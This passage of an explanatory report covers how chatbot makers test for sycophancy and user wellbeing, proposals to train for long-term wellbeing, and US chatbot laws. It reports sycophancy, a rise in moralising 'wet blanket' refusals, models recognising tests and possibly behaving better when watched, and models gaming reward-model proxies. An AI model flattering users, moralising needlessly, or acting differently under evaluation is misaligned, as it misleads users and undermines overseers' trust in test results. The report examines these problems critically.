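| Model | Compared with | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | August 2025 version | 92% of answers in hard mental health conversations met OpenAI's standards, up from 27% | OpenAI |
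| Claude Sonnet 5, June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | Much less sycophancy, slightly more discouraging or moralising answers | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | About the same on user wellbeing | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better in all six tests for users under 18, including emotional reliance | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Mythos 5 | Mixed on safety tests that include user wellbeing | Anthropic |

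Companies can reduce the behaviour they test for, but Anthropic's result for Sonnet 5 shows a possible side effect. As sycophancy fell, discouraging answers, which Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, became slightly more common. The easiest way for a model to pass a sycophancy test is to disagree more. If a test has 100 questions where the user is always wrong, a chatbot that always disagrees will score 100%. Adding 100 questions where the user is right would bring its score down to 50%.

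OpenAI builds its tests from conversations in which existing models did badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. This method can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each give bad answers in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made entirely of the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one about 10% of the time or less.

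Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI found signs of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 8.83% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 0.75% of the original records the tasks came from. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will overstate how well it treats users.

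A model may also behave differently in tests than in a finished product because the two can use different instructions. The instructions Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests. If another company built an app on the same model without those instructions, its users would not get that protection.

All of these tests grade the chatbot's answers and don't measure what happens to the user. They are probably most useful as minimum standards that a new version has to meet. A minimum standard, like Meta's ceiling on reward-model win rates, gives developers no reason to keep raising a score, so it puts less pressure on the measure than a target would.

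### Training for longer-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want companies to go further and train chatbots for users' long-term wellbeing. They propose that every provider offer at least one mode trained this way, which users could choose for personal advice and support. The default could stay as it is for coding, summaries and other tasks where people can judge an answer at once. In the new mode, users would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks through a problem with them or challenges them like a coach. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

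Their example is someone who repeatedly asks whether a romantic interest is just busy. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, and most people would rate it well. Over several weeks, the same reassurance can keep the person from facing the fact that the other person isn't interested. No rating of a single answer would reveal this, so Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal:

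- **Behaviour in each answer.** The cheapest option is to reward habits that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these habits lead to better outcomes.
- **Predicted outcomes.** A model could learn to predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out, and the company could reward the chatbot whenever the prediction improves.
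- **Whole conversations.** The most expensive option is to compare complete conversations by whether people later felt regret or greater clarity.

A chatbot rewarded for changes in a predicted outcome can't gain extra reward by upsetting users and then comforting them, because the rewards add up to the overall change. If the prediction goes from 3 to 5, down to 4 and up to 6, the rewards are +2, −1 and +2, which total +3, the same as going directly from 3 to 6. But the prediction is still a proxy, and a chatbot trained hard to raise it could learn to produce conversations that only look as though they will end well, as language models did with the reward models in Gao's experiments. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this method helps identify which answers deserve credit but doesn't define the right goal.

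The proposal is a position paper and includes no trial of a chatbot trained this way. It cites some evidence that the problem it addresses is real, from a study in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve.

One objection is that a company should not decide what is good for its users. People disagree about whether a good life means pleasure, achievement, faith or family, and a chatbot that millions consult could push them all towards its maker's view. A company that claims to know users' real interests could also use that claim to justify keeping them subscribed.

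Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode would be optional and reversible, and that the company would have to state what it optimises for. They accept that defaults and labels would still steer people. A company that trains for approval also chooses what to promote, even if it never says so. The objection is therefore strongest against a single hidden definition of wellbeing, and much weaker against asking users what they want to achieve and checking later whether they did. Even this approach could go wrong if a chatbot learned to steer people towards easy goals.

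An opt-in mode would also probably reach few people. Only a few percent of users change the settings on most feeds, and people who enjoy being flattered have little reason to turn the flattery off. Turning the mode on by default would reach more of the people who need it, but would be harder to defend against the charge of paternalism.

Another objection is that following up on people's lives invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that any follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible. This would protect privacy, but the company would get fewer answers, and from a less representative group.

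### What the law requires

In the United States, most legal duties for companion chatbots come from state law. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 had become law by the end of July. New York's 2025 law requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California's 2025 law requires a plan for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For minors, it also requires reminders every three hours to take a break and a notice that the chatbot isn't human.

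Many later laws and bills follow California's. Typical provisions include annual safety reports, a ban on chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and limits on manipulative design and unpredictable rewards for minors. JCOTS notes that the terms are often vague and that long lists of exemptions might exclude mainstream chatbots. Congress had not passed a chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved a bill that would require break reminders for minors and let them turn off personalised recommendations on online platforms.

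None of the duties JCOTS describes stops a company from using return visits as a goal or thumbs-ups as a training reward. A company's chatbot can remind teenagers every three hours to take a break while its developers run A/B tests to find which version brings more of them back the next morning. Limits on manipulative design come closest to preventing this, because they rule out some of the ways to raise these metrics.

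JCOTS suggests that Virginia go further by requiring an easy way to leave a chat, a default version with limited sycophancy, and follow-on questions only for users who turn them on. It acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that particular design features cause harm across the population, but argues that the severe cases justify acting now and reviewing the results after a year.

Its proposals for risk assessments and reports of harmful incidents could give outsiders some of the data that only companies have now. These reports would need checking too, because if regulators judged companies by the number of incidents they reported, a company could improve its record by looking less hard for them.
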